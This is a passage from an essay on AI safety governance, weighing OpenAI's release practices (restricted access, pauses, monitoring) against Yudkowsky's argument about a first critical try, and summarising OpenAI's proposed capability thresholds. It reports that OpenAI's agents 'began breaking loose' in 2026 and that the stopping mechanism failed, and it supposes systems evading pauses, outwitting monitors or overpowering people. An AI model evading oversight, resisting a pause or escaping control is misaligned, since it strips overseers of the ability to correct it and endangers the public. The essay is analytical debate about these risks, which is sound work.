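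| A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation will refuse harmful tasks | Model behaviour | Held only in part for agents |

Lessons about running a release stay useful longer because they do not require anyone to know in advance what will go wrong. A company that limits access and watches closely can catch a failure it did not foresee. This part of OpenAI's case holds up best against the argument from the first critical try, because it does not depend on the next model resembling the last.

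But these practices rest on assumptions about models too. Restricting access limits the damage only if the system stays within the restrictions. A pause works only if the system cannot evade or prevent it, and monitoring works only if the monitor can understand what the system is doing. OpenAI's mechanism for stopping a model had already failed once by September 2026, and that model was not trying to take control of anything. If a system could overpower people, a trial with a hundred users would be as dangerous as a full release. Operational lessons probably stay useful for many more generations of models than lessons about behaviour do, and then fail at about the level of capability that Yudkowsky's argument concerns.

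Long before that, a company also needs people who will act on what they see. Christiano thinks the companies' risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) stress that OpenAI's agents began breaking loose in May but that the company did not give the public even a partial account until the end of July.

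OpenAI has since proposed limits that would apply before a failure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, which was also Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that nobody could wait. The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.
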